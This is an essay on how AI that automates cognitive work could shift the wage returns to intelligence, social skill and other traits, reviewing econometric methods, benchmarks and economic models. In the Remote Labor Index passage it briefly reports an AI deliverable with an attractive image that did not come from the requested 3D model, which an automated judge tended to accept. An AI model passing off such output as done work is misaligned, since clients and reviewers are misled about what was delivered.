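# How automating cognitive work could change which human traits are paid

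## Why some human traits are paid more than others

In labour economics, the return to a trait is how much more a person earns, other things equal, for having more of it. Employers pay extra for reasoning ability, social skills, diligence, steady hands and good looks. These returns differ in size and change over the decades. David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) found that the return to social skills in the United States was much larger in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. AI that does intellectual work may change the returns again. Because a return measures differences in pay between people, it can fall even while everyone's pay rises.

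### How economists estimate a return

Suppose a survey holds the hourly wages and reasoning-test scores of ten thousand people. Raw scores have no natural unit, so an economist first converts them into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On an IQ scale one standard deviation is 15 points, and someone one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84% of people. The economist then fits an equation of this form:

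log(wage) = a + b × score + c × controls + error

Because the equation uses the logarithm of pay, b is roughly the proportional difference in pay between people whose test scores are one standard deviation apart. If b is 0.10, the person with the higher score earns about 10.5% more, or $22.10 an hour compared with $20. The controls are factors such as age, region and parents' income, whose effects on pay could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the test score.

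Much of the disagreement over returns is about which controls to include. Adding years of schooling to the equation might lower b from 0.10 to 0.06, because able people tend to stay in school longer and employers pay for the degree. Both numbers are right. The 0.10 is the total return to ability, including the part that comes through schooling, and the 0.06 is the return among people with equal schooling. Controlling for occupation raises the same problem. Ability also raises pay by getting people into law or engineering, and an equation that compares lawyers only with lawyers leaves that out.

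The estimate also includes the effects of discrimination. If managers promote good-looking people because they wrongly assume such people are competent, b will reflect a return to looks that is unrelated to output.

Traits also overlap, so an estimate of one trait's effect on earnings can include some of another's. *Dimensions of skill*, a set of MIT lecture slides by David Autor (2026), reproduces results from a Finnish study by Jokela and colleagues (2017). The Finnish military tested conscripts on three kinds of reasoning and eight personality traits, and men born in 1976 outscored men born in 1962 on nearly everything. Jokela and colleagues regressed the men's earnings at ages 30 to 34 on their scores, then used the result to convert the rise in scores into a rise in predicted earnings. When the two sets of scores were analysed separately, the rise in personality scores predicted about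 12% higher earnings and the rise in reasoning scores about 10%. With both sets in one equation, the figures fell to 7% and 8% respectively, because men who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on the other.

Noise in the tests has the opposite effect. A man who slept badly before his test gets a score that measures him poorly, and errors like this bias b towards zero. When Jokela and colleagues used brothers' scores to correct for noise, the personality figure rose by about nine percentage points. They think this correction is too large, since an able brother may also help a man find a good job.

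### Why a useful trait can lose its price

The return to a trait, like a price, depends on how scarce the trait is and how much production needs it. Neither is the same as usefulness, as physical strength illustrates.

Suppose an average labourer digging a railway cutting by hand shifts ten cubic metres of earth a day and a strong one shifts twelve (the numbers here are invented). At a dollar per cubic metre, the strong man earns 20% more. Then the contractor buys a steam excavator that moves earth for five cents per cubic metre. The strong man can still shift twelve cubic metres, and the railway still needs the earth moved, but no contractor will now pay him more than the machine's price, so his extra two cubic metres earn him ten cents a day instead of two dollars.

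The stronger man still has a 20% advantage in hand digging, but neither man can make a living from it any more. Both leave for other work, perhaps driving the excavator, where the stronger man produces about as much as the weaker one. The return to strength, measured across all workers, collapses only once they move. An economist who studied just the remaining hand diggers would miss this collapse.

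Economists call a machine a substitute for a skill when it lowers the skill's value and a complement when it raises it. The excavator substituted for muscle and complemented the skills of the mechanics who kept it running. It probably also complemented the skills of the engineers who planned excavations, because cheap digging made it worth planning projects that nobody would have paid for before. Strength still earns money in work that machines can't do, such as carrying pianos up staircases for removal firms, and a handful of athletes earn fortunes from it.

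The wage return to a trait can change without automation if the trait becomes more or less common. James Flynn's 1984 study found that Americans gained roughly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. If more people reason well and employers need no more reasoning than before, the return to reasoning should fall. But employers' needs were also changing over those decades, and separating the two effects takes long wage records.

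### What researchers measure when they measure a trait

Economists use "cognitive ability" to mean what reasoning, verbal and mathematical tests measure. In the United States, it is commonly measured with the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the military gives to recruits and researchers have also given to large samples of young civilians. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, charts how earnings rise with people's percentile on this test. Analytical skill is narrower and refers to skill at non-routine reasoning tasks in a job, such as analysis, programming or drafting.

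Test scores are an imperfect measure of ability. Autor's slides include a study by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) of 201 children who worked in the markets of Kolkata. Undercover buyers asked them for odd quantities of two goods and paid with a large note. By the second try, at least 95% of the children had calculated the bill and the change correctly, most of them without paper. On a standard school arithmetic test, 32% of the same children could do division. Estimates of the return to test scores can therefore leave out abilities that people use at work every day.

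Noncognitive skills are traits that ability tests do not measure, such as social skills, persistence and emotional stability. The category is a loose mix, and Autor writes of the term in his slides, "I still don't know what this means". Social skills matter most here, meaning skill at working with, persuading, teaching, caring for and coordinating other people. Some researchers infer them from questionnaires. The Hamilton Project's index of noncognitive skills, for instance, includes extroversion and extracurricular activities, though joining clubs at school is only a rough guide to how well someone will deal with customers as an adult.

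Diligence is also usually measured by questionnaire, under the name conscientiousness. The Finnish military's scales for dutifulness, deliberation and achievement striving measure similar traits. As with all such measures, people can adjust their answers to look good. Measuring diligence separately from sociability is still useful, because a single noncognitive index can hide differences in how the two are paid. Izadi and Tuhkuri, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2025), followed half a million Finnish men from 2001 to 2015 and found that the return to extraversion rose while the return to conscientiousness stayed flat.

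Researchers measure appearance by asking several people to rate a face, in person or from a photograph, and averaging the ratings. The beauty premium is the extra pay that people rated good-looking earn over comparable people rated average or plain. Manual skill gets the least attention of these traits. Timed dexterity tests exist, but wage surveys seldom include them, and researchers mostly infer manual skill from a person's occupation.

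### Where the data come from

Most American estimates rest on two surveys, the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth. One has followed people born between 1957 and 1964, the other people born between 1980 and 1984, and both recorded AFQT scores and later wages. Deming could compare the two cohorts because he could build similar skill measures and controls in both surveys. The comparison is limited because it covers only two cohorts, and much besides technology changed between them.

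In Sweden's military enlistment records, psychologists rated each man's noncognitive ability in a personal interview, so the ratings do not rely on a self-report questionnaire. Each man also took a cognitive test, and both assessments took place before his career could affect the results. Using these records, Lindqvist and Vestman (2011) found in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* that men with very low earnings or no job tended to lack noncognitive ability, while cognitive ability was the better predictor of earnings above the median. A drawback is that the records cover only men.

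A third source, the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, describes jobs instead of people. It lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the skills and abilities it requires. Researchers use it to treat a job as a task bundle, the set of tasks one worker does, and to score AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The OECD working paper *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* combines O*NET's job descriptions with AI experts' ratings of how far machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities. The experts thought machines could already replicate several high-level cognitive skills, but high-skilled occupations still had lower risk because they also require abilities that machines lack. Even in the jobs most at risk, only 18% to 27% of the required skills were highly automatable.

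An exposure score doesn't show whether AI would substitute for workers or complement them. AI that does a paralegal's research and AI that lets the paralegal handle three times as many cases produce the same high score, though the first substitutes for the paralegal and the second may well be a complement. The ratings also become outdated quickly.

### What AI systems can do at work in late 2026

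METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress using the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes on a set of mostly software and research tasks. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has since added much longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and were getting harder to measure. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work.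 It uses real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's product is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in late 2025 and on 15.8% less than a year later.

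These figures are an uneven guide to ordinary jobs. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, and that one leading model's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that benchmark projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score does not mean a model can automate a profession. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its employees' real tasks. Models are also weaker where no one can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models and judged none of them useful. The same report puts the newest models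 at "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, against "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the weakness may not last.

### Three views of what happens to intelligence

One view is that AI will reduce pay for intelligence as machines reduced pay for strength. If a machine supplies analysis for a few dollars, employers have less reason to pay for someone who is somewhat better at it, and will pay instead for what the machine cannot supply, such as a good manner with clients, reliability, dexterity, and perhaps a pleasant face. Deming's *The Value of Soft Skills in the Labor Market* cites Autor's argument that new technologies tend to raise the importance of skills that still have no good substitute. Whether this applies to intelligence depends on how much of a clever person's work AI takes over. If it takes over only part, there could still be plenty of work for clever people,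 just as an excavator that could dig but not load would have left plenty for strong men.

The opposite view is that AI complements intelligence, because somebody has to choose the problem and notice when the answer is wrong. The Remote Labor Index offers a little evidence that noticing is hard. An automated judge built for the index accepted 17.9% of the projects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model delivered, while human evaluators accepted about 6%. One deliverable included an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not come from the 3D model the client had asked for, and a reviewer had to open the project file to find out. If checking stays this demanding, people who do it well should earn more as the volume of machine output grows. If the next generation of models can check too, the argument becomes much weaker.

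Intelligence might also keep or gain value for a few people and lose it for most, as strength did. A small number of researchers, founders or lawyers whose judgement is still better than AI's could direct many AI agents at once and sell the results widely, while a merely good analyst competes with software. This would be easy to miss in the data because the coefficient b is an average. A fall across the middle of the distribution could cancel out a steep rise at the top and leave the estimate almost unchanged.

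## Theories of how automation changes the value of a skill

Economists have built some models in which AI lowers the reward for intelligence and others in which AI raises it. Their results differ mostly because of a few assumptions about how AI enters the work, and an example job with only two tasks is enough to show several of them.

### Two workers and one machine

Suppose a consultant's output is her analysis score multiplied by her client-handling score. Both scores use an invented scale that can go above 1. Multiplying them makes the value of each task depend on the other, since good analysis is worth little if the client ignores it. Worker A scores 0.9 on analysis and 0.6 on client handling. Worker B scores 0.6 on analysis and 0.8 on client handling.

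| What AI does to analysis | A's output | B's output | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 12.5% more |
| Sets it at 0.95 for both | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 | 25% less |
| Doubles each worker's score | 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 12.5% more |
| Triples A's and doubles B's | 2.7 × 0.6 = 1.62 | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 69% more |

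Both workers produce more with either kind of AI than without it. If pay follows output, A still earns more than the other worker when the tool multiplies what people can already do, but less when it gives everyone the same analysis. She could even earn less than she did without AI. With analysis at 0.95, her output rises by about 6%, but her pay falls if a larger supply of competent advice lowers the price by 10%.

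Once AI sets everyone's analysis at 0.95, the return to analysis is zero. The return to client handling, as economists usually measure it, stays the same in this example, because a consultant who is 10% better with clients than an otherwise identical colleague produces 10% more both before and after AI. The skill is worth more in money, because an extra 0.1 of client handling now adds 0.095 to B's output instead of 0.06. For the proportional return to rise too, the tasks must depend on each other more tightly than multiplication implies, so that a poor manner with clients limits the value of the whole job. A separate argument, about demand, is that buyers could shift their spending towards work in which the person is part of the product.

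*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) generalizes this model. A worker uses AI for a task only when AI does the task better than she does, so neither A nor B uses it for analysis until its score passes 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.9 only B uses it, and he overtakes A when it reaches 0.675. A study that tested AI at 0.65 would therefore find the gap closing, while one at 0.8 would find a wider gap, with B ahead.

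The result is different if one worker is better at everything. Suppose worker C scores 0.6 on analysis and 0.4 on clients, so C's output is 0.24. As AI improves to 0.9, C's output rises to 0.36 while A's stays at 0.54. Beyond 0.9, A uses AI too, and the absolute gap between them starts growing again. Benzell and Myers stress this reversal and warn against using one experiment to predict the effects of better AI. But the ratio of A's output to C's falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there, so a wage equation in logarithms would show no rebound in the gap unless the tasks were more tightly linked.

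The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people who reason well also handle others well. Benzell and Myers collected estimates of the correlation between cognitive and social skills that run from about 0.1 to 0.7, so pairs like A and C should be more common than pairs like A and B. For cognitive and manual skills the estimates run from −0.4 to 0.1, so a shift towards manual work would change people's ranking more. However, a firm that hires to a fixed overall standard will take a weak analyst only if he is good with clients, so the two skills can be negatively correlated among its staff even though they are positively correlated in the population. The same AI could then change the ranking of staff within one consultancy while narrowing gaps across the whole profession.

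The model assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are, but in some experiments people did worse with AI, apparently because they trusted it too much. The model also holds jobs, prices and the workforce fixed.

### The judgement argument

In the last row of the table, a tool would triple one person's analysis and only double another's. University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb think the reason is judgement. Their 2025 paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, separates judgement from implementation skill, which is how well a person turns effort into results. It describes two kinds of judgement: opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved, and payoff judgement is knowing which action to take once the situation is clear.

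In their model, a designer works in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ and carries it out for a net gain M, and she stops when she spots nothing. The expected value of her work is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

A designer with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a designer with γ = 0.8 makes four. If each improvement is worth M = 10, they produce 10 and 40. Design software that raises M to 20 raises their output to 20 and 80, which doubles the gap between them but leaves the ratio unchanged. Before the software, a designer who seldom spotted improvements could compensate by drawing very well, which gave her a higher M. When the software draws for everyone, M is nearly the same for all designers, and differences in output come mostly from γ.

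Better AI can also make payoff judgement less valuable. A doctor who knows the right treatment for each disease benefits from an AI that diagnoses more accurately. But she will also put less effort into diagnosis herself, and if she cuts back so much that the final diagnosis gets worse, her knowledge of treatments becomes less valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues expect gaps between workers to narrow at first, while the tool replaces implementation, and to widen later as differences in judgement become more important. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) give a rougher rule in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, which is that AI narrows gaps where workers differ in how well they predict and widens them where workers differ in how well they pick out good suggestions.

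This argument supports a lasting return to intelligence only if more intelligent people tend to have better judgement and AI lacks it. Neither condition is certain. Nobody has shown that the model's parameter γ rises steeply with reasoning scores, and a shopkeeper with average scores may spot opportunities that an analyst with high scores misses. If AI proposes the improvements itself, it raises everyone's γ to much the same level, as in the second row of the table.

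### Removing the easy or the hard part of a job

Pay also depends on how many other people could do the job. Autor and Thompson centred a theory on this in *Expertise* (2025). They define expertise as the capability to perform specific tasks, usually acquired through training. They assume that expertise has a single ranking, so that anyone who can do a hard task can do every easier one, and that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't.

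If a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, the work left is mostly difficult, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls. In both cases, wages and employment move in opposite directions. In older theories, automation simply reduces demand for workers, so both fall.

In 1980 American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine record-keeping, much of which computers later took over. Accounting clerks were left mostly with problem-solving, such as working out why two sets of books disagree, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting and stocking. By 2018 accounting clerks' real hourly wages had risen 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17, and their numbers had fallen 32%. Inventory clerks' real hourly wages had fallen 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43, and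 their numbers had risen 175%, from about 540,000 to 1.48 million.

*Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, examines 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018 and finds that when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that lost tasks shrank. Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They scored a task's expertise by the words in its description, counting rare words that belong to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, as signs of expertise.

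These are correlations between occupational averages, and each average covers only people still in the job. If the worst-paid accounting clerks left, the average wage would rise even if no clerk got a raise. Autor and Thompson also concede that the number of clerks may have fallen because cheaper bookkeeping satisfied customers' demand for it. Their model rules this out by assuming that a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%. The vocabulary measure probably undercounts social skill too, since calming an angry customer is difficult but takes no rare words to describe.

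The theory implies that the same AI can raise the return to intelligence in one job and lower it in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is expert work for an editorial assistant but a side task for a professor. A machine that proofreads could lower the assistant's pay while freeing the professor's time. The effect can also change direction within one job. Software took over the thinking part of Amazon's warehouse jobs, and those jobs became plentiful and easy to enter. Robots are now taking over the lifting, and the remaining jobs may be fewer, more technical and better paid.

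The assumption that workers fall into a single ranking is the theory's weakest for predicting which traits pay. Neither consultant A nor consultant B outranks the other. If AI takes over the analysis and most people can handle clients, consultancy becomes an easy job. If few can, it becomes a job for people like B. Autor and Thompson reasonably treat greeting customers as a task that nearly anyone can do. Fewer people can keep a furious client from leaving, so the theory's prediction for social skills depends on how much client work is like that.

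### Bottlenecks

In Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, one badly done task ruins the value of all the others. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together to determine output.

Suppose a lawyer has nine hours for research, drafting and advising the client. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the three qualities multiplied together (the numbers are again invented). Three hours on each gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine does the research at quality 3, as well as she did, she can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other tasks, and output rises to 3 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 60.75. A machine half as good at research would still raise output, to about 30, because her extra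 time on drafting and advising more than makes up for the worse research.

In this example, automating a third of the lawyer's job makes her remaining hours much more valuable. A forecaster who subtracted that third, based on an exposure score, would expect less demand for her. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that linear exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, and that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. The gain goes to whoever is good at the remaining tasks. For the lawyer, those might be legal strategy, which rewards reasoning, or persuading a nervous client to settle, which rewards other traits.

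The gain depends on extra time improving quality, and often it doesn't. A receptionist with twice as long for each call is not twice as good. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that cheaper legal work may attract new clients or just reduce the number of lawyers firms need. He also notes that wages become harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job, because the worker's contribution is then at its most valuable but the firm also has its best alternative to paying her.

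### Whether a task can leave the job

In the lawyer example, the machine takes over research and the rest of the job stays the same. In many jobs, it is expensive to separate one task from the others. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI either helps a worker with one task or does it alone and leaves the other to her. If the tasks are cheap to separate, which the paper calls a weak bundle, AI does one of them and the job narrows. If they are expensive to separate, which it calls a strong bundle, AI makes the worker better at the whole job and she keeps most of the revenue from it.

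Luis Garicano's *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, gives three reasons a bundle of tasks can be strong. First, nobody may be able to tell in advance which task a customer needs, and handing the customer back and forth between AI and staff costs too much. For example, a routine complaint about a bug may turn out to be a serious problem with the account. Second, doing one task can improve another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Third, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused a failure, so courts and clients want one person to be responsible.

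Travel agents had a weakly bundled job, which automation split up. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remain plan elaborate trips for a fee. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Accountants are Garicano's example of a strong bundle. In 2013 Frey and Osborne put the probability of automating their work at 94%, but the United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show their employment growing by 5% by 2034. An accountant who signs an audit is legally responsible for it. The same projections show employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falling by 6%.

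Like the accounting clerks' raise, the travel agents' gain may partly reflect who left the occupation. Their case also shows that a weak bundle can be bad for an occupation but good for its best members. Garicano expects AI to quickly become good enough at jobs made up of clean, verifiable tasks, and the price of those tasks to collapse, according to the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's summary of his July 2026 talk. He makes exceptions for jobs protected by demand, regulation or a taste for human service.

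Both this theory and Autor and Thompson's start from existing jobs, but firms can redesign those jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how they do it. Giving an easy task to an expert wastes expensive time, but giving it to someone else means that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Firms set job boundaries where these two losses balance. In the model, a job's wage reflects its most expert task. If so, removing a job's easy tasks would not raise its wage unless the hardest task changed or expertise became scarcer, which seems hard to reconcile with Autor and Thompson's account of the accounting clerks. Gans also finds that a strong bundle of tasks can protect a senior job while the junior job that used to include the automated task disappears.

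### AI as worker or as assistant

Garicano's knowledge-hierarchy model (2000) starts from problems instead of tasks. Workers meet problems of varying difficulty and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more, called a solver. Helping takes up some of the solver's time.

Suppose a worker can solve 60% of problems, an expert can solve 95%, and each request for help takes a tenth of the expert's working day. A worker who handles one problem a day asks for help on 40% of them, which takes 4% of the expert's time, so one expert can support 25 workers. Together they solve 23.75 problems a day, compared with 15 for the workers alone. With an expert who could solve only 90%, the total would be 22.5. The better expert's advantage is therefore 1.25 problems a day with a team, compared with 0.05 if each expert worked alone on one problem a day. This is why pay rises so steeply with knowledge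 near the top of a firm, and anything that lets an expert direct more work makes the rise steeper.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this model as agents that all have the same fixed level of knowledge. It assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, and its results depend on whether AI can work alone.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, who gains from AI depends on how much it knows and whether it can work autonomously or only advise. If autonomous AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the best solvers, who used to help workers with hard problems, switch to directing AI agents. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with AI for routine work and no longer get those experts' help. If autonomous AI knows as much as a solver, it pushes some solvers into routine work, but the least knowledgeable gain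 because expert help becomes cheap. The most knowledgeable gain in both cases. If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable gain most, since it helps them with hard problems and does not compete for their work. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, so a government that restricted AI to advising would accept less output in return for less inequality. Ide and Talamàs think the distinction between autonomous and advisory AI explains why studies of AI assistants often find weaker workers gaining while some labour-market data show AI complementing the highly skilled.

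Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers an economy with more computing power than there are problems for it to work on. If AI can work alone, everyone who knows less than it does becomes unemployed, while those who know more handle its failures. As AI improves, fewer people know enough to keep a job. Most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a firm with customers. If AI always needs a person, everyone works and all income goes to labour, but wages bunch together because deep knowledge adds little when a nearly free and highly capable AI is already helping.

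The shortage of problems may never arise. In Garicano's model, entrepreneurs can create new problems at a cost C, which covers turning a vague need into a job that AI can attempt and someone can check. If AI has a 0.8 chance of solving a typical problem and a solution is worth 1, new problems are worth creating as long as C is below 0.8. Entrepreneurs then keep creating them until computing power is scarce again, and human time keeps its value because it saves computing power. This would help workers with modest skills, and it means that data access, liability rules and verification methods could matter as much for wages as model quality.

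Garicano uses radiology as an example of AI that needs a person. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. This is partly because scans vary more in practice than in benchmarks, and partly because of liability. Legislatures could change liability rules, so forecasts based on whether AI can work without a person depend partly on what the law will be.

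### When more intelligence adds little

In a 2025 Brookings working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy's production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs hands or presence. Each sector needs the other. For example, a restaurant with good recipes still needs a cook.

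Their model uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A simple version with an elasticity of one half is

output = 2 / (1/P + 1/I)

where P is physical production and I is intelligence. With P fixed at 1, raising I from 1 to 2 lifts output from 1 to 1.33. At I = 10 output is 1.82, and at I = 100 it is 1.98. It never reaches 2, however much intelligence the economy adds.

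In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI automates more intelligence tasks. At first the extra output makes everyone's work more valuable. Later, workers displaced from the intelligence sector crowd into the physical sector, which lowers wages by more than the extra output raises them. Wages can fall only if the intelligence sector's share of employment is shrinking, so economists could treat a shrinking share as an early warning, though it does not guarantee a fall. The path of wages also depends on how fast AI grows. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation phase and level off some time after it. If it doubles every 24 months and the two sectors can easily replace each other, wages rise, fall, and then grow again once automation is complete.

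Kording and Marinescu model the average wage. All workers in the model are alike, so it includes no return to any trait, and applying it to intelligence requires a further assumption. If people who reason well have less of an edge in physical work, the return to cognitive ability should fall as they move there. But the model's physical sector includes surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, and a clever surgeon presumably still has an edge. The inference that the return will fall is therefore safer for skill in remote analysis than for intelligence in general.

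Their evidence for saturation is also indirect. They cite findings that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful and that cognitive ability dips slightly among the very highest earners. These findings compare people with one another, so they are weak evidence about what an economy could do with millions of additional machine analysts. AI that designed and ran cheap robots would also ease the physical limit.

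### Returns that fall only in the middle

Several of these models, including Ide and Talamàs's model with solver-level autonomous AI, imply that AI could hurt people in the middle of the knowledge ranking more than people at either end. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence*, describes a similar pattern within a single skill, coding. Basic coding may become more useful, because someone who can read a little code can get AI to write the rest. Advanced coding keeps its value while AI can't do it. AI replaces intermediate coding, which takes years to learn. Peterson calls this a substitution trap, because schools that use AI to teach coding more efficiently may steer students to that intermediate level.

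The usual wage equation, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of pay, can miss a large fall in the value of one step up in skill. Suppose basic, intermediate and advanced coders earn $20, $30 and $50 an hour before AI, and $22, $23 and $55 after it. Moving from basic to intermediate raises pay by 50% before AI but only about 5% after it. With equal numbers of coders at each level, the line has the same slope in both cases, because advanced coders still earn 2.5 times as much as basic coders.

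Peterson's result about the middle comes from an extension of a model, and the paper's survey of 20 educators tests a different assumption. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) offers a reason why top skills might keep their value, at least for a while. In its model, routine workers apply existing knowledge and geniuses create new knowledge, at a cost that rises with distance from what people already know. When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the most novel questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Over a longer period, AI may displace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. The threshold for "advanced" also rises as AI improves, so AI may reach the top level before someone finishes five years of training for it.

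### The assumptions that decide the answer

The theories conflict most directly over how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI halves the labour in a tax return and the price falls by half. If each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1.5%, clients buy 2.8 times as many returns and tax preparers' total hours rise by 41%. If it raises sales by only 0.5%, their hours fall by 29%. Autor and Thompson assume demand is responsive. In Garicano, Li and Wu's model, weak-bundle jobs are damaged only when demand is sufficiently unresponsive. Economists who agree on what AI does in a tax office could therefore still disagree about whether the office will hire.

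Researchers can more easily settle how AI changes one worker's output compared with another's. Experimenters could first measure how skilled each worker and the AI are at each task, as Benzell and Myers recommend, but few studies have done this. Without those measurements, a finding that AI helped weaker workers could mean that AI is still worse than the strong workers and will soon pass them, or that the strong workers are better at something AI doesn't do. These two explanations lead to very different predictions for the return to intelligence.

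Forecasts based on AI autonomy or computing costs will need regular revision because both are changing quickly. The structure of jobs changes more slowly because it depends on contracts, licences and habits as well as technology.

In these models, workers are also paid for their skill at particular tasks, whereas cognitive tests measure a general ability that helps people learn new tasks. Most of the models fix the list of tasks in advance. Autor and Thompson point out that American statistical agencies did not recognise web designer as an occupation before 1990 or data scientist before 2018, and they expect AI to bring new kinds of expertise too. If people who score well on reasoning tests learn new work fastest, the return to cognitive ability might not fall even as AI devalues one analytical skill after another. That would require new work to keep appearing, and people to learn it before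 AI does.

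## Wage records from before generative AI

Between 1980 and 2012, computers took over much of the clerical and factory work that follows fixed rules. Wage surveys and tax records cover this period, so economists can see how pay for different traits changed. In the United States, the wage return to cognitive ability was lower in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s, and in Sweden it fell after 2000. The return to social or noncognitive skill rose in both countries. Economists still disagree about the size and causes of these changes.

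### Teamwork as trade

Deming's study contains a theory of why social skill raises wages, which treats coworkers like countries that trade goods. Suppose two event planners each have a wedding to organise. One is much better at budgets and the other at dealing with suppliers, so both weddings go better if they swap work. But some of the value is lost in the swap, because colleagues misunderstand each other and have to redo things. In the model, each worker has a social skill S between 0 and 1, and when one does a task for the other, the task keeps only a fraction S₁ × S₂ of its value. That fraction is 81% if both planners have S = 0.9 and 49% if both have S = 0.7.

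A planner therefore hands over a task only when her colleague's advantage in it is large enough to cover the loss. Each keeps the tasks in the middle, where neither has much of an advantage, and the share of tasks in this untraded band is

w = −ln(S₁ × S₂) / θ

The table applies Deming's equations to pairs of equally able workers. The parameter θ measures how much the workers' relative productivity varies from task to task. When θ = 1, each worker is about 2.7 times as productive as the other at her best task, and when θ = 2, about 7.4 times. If w is 1 or more, each works alone.

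| Social skill of each worker | θ | Tasks that they don't trade | Output gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 71% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 36% | 23% |

The more sociable pair produces about 14% more than the other pair when θ is 1 and about 21% more when θ is 2, so social skill is worth more when people differ more in what they do well. Deming thinks computers made social skill more valuable by taking over repetitive tasks, which led firms to move staff into teams that dealt with whatever came up. He can't observe θ, so he uses O*NET ratings of how routine each occupation is. More routine occupations tend to need much less social skill, and the correlation between the two ratings is −0.68.

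In the model, cognitive ability multiplies the output of everything a worker does. The same improvement in social skill therefore raises output by the same percentage for all workers, but it is worth more dollars to those with higher cognitive ability. An improvement that adds 14% to output, for example, is worth about $2.80 an hour to someone earning $20 and $5.60 to someone earning $40.

### American estimates

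Deming estimated the return to social skill from about 126,000 yearly wage records of some 11,000 Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Their survey included no test of social skill, so he built a measure from how outgoing people said they were in 1981, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school and whether they played a school sport. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this measure was associated with 10.7% higher hourly pay. When he controlled for AFQT scores, the figure fell to 5.5%, compared with 20.6% for a one standard deviation higher AFQT score. Controlling for schooling and other noncognitive skills as well lowered the social skill figure to 2.9%.

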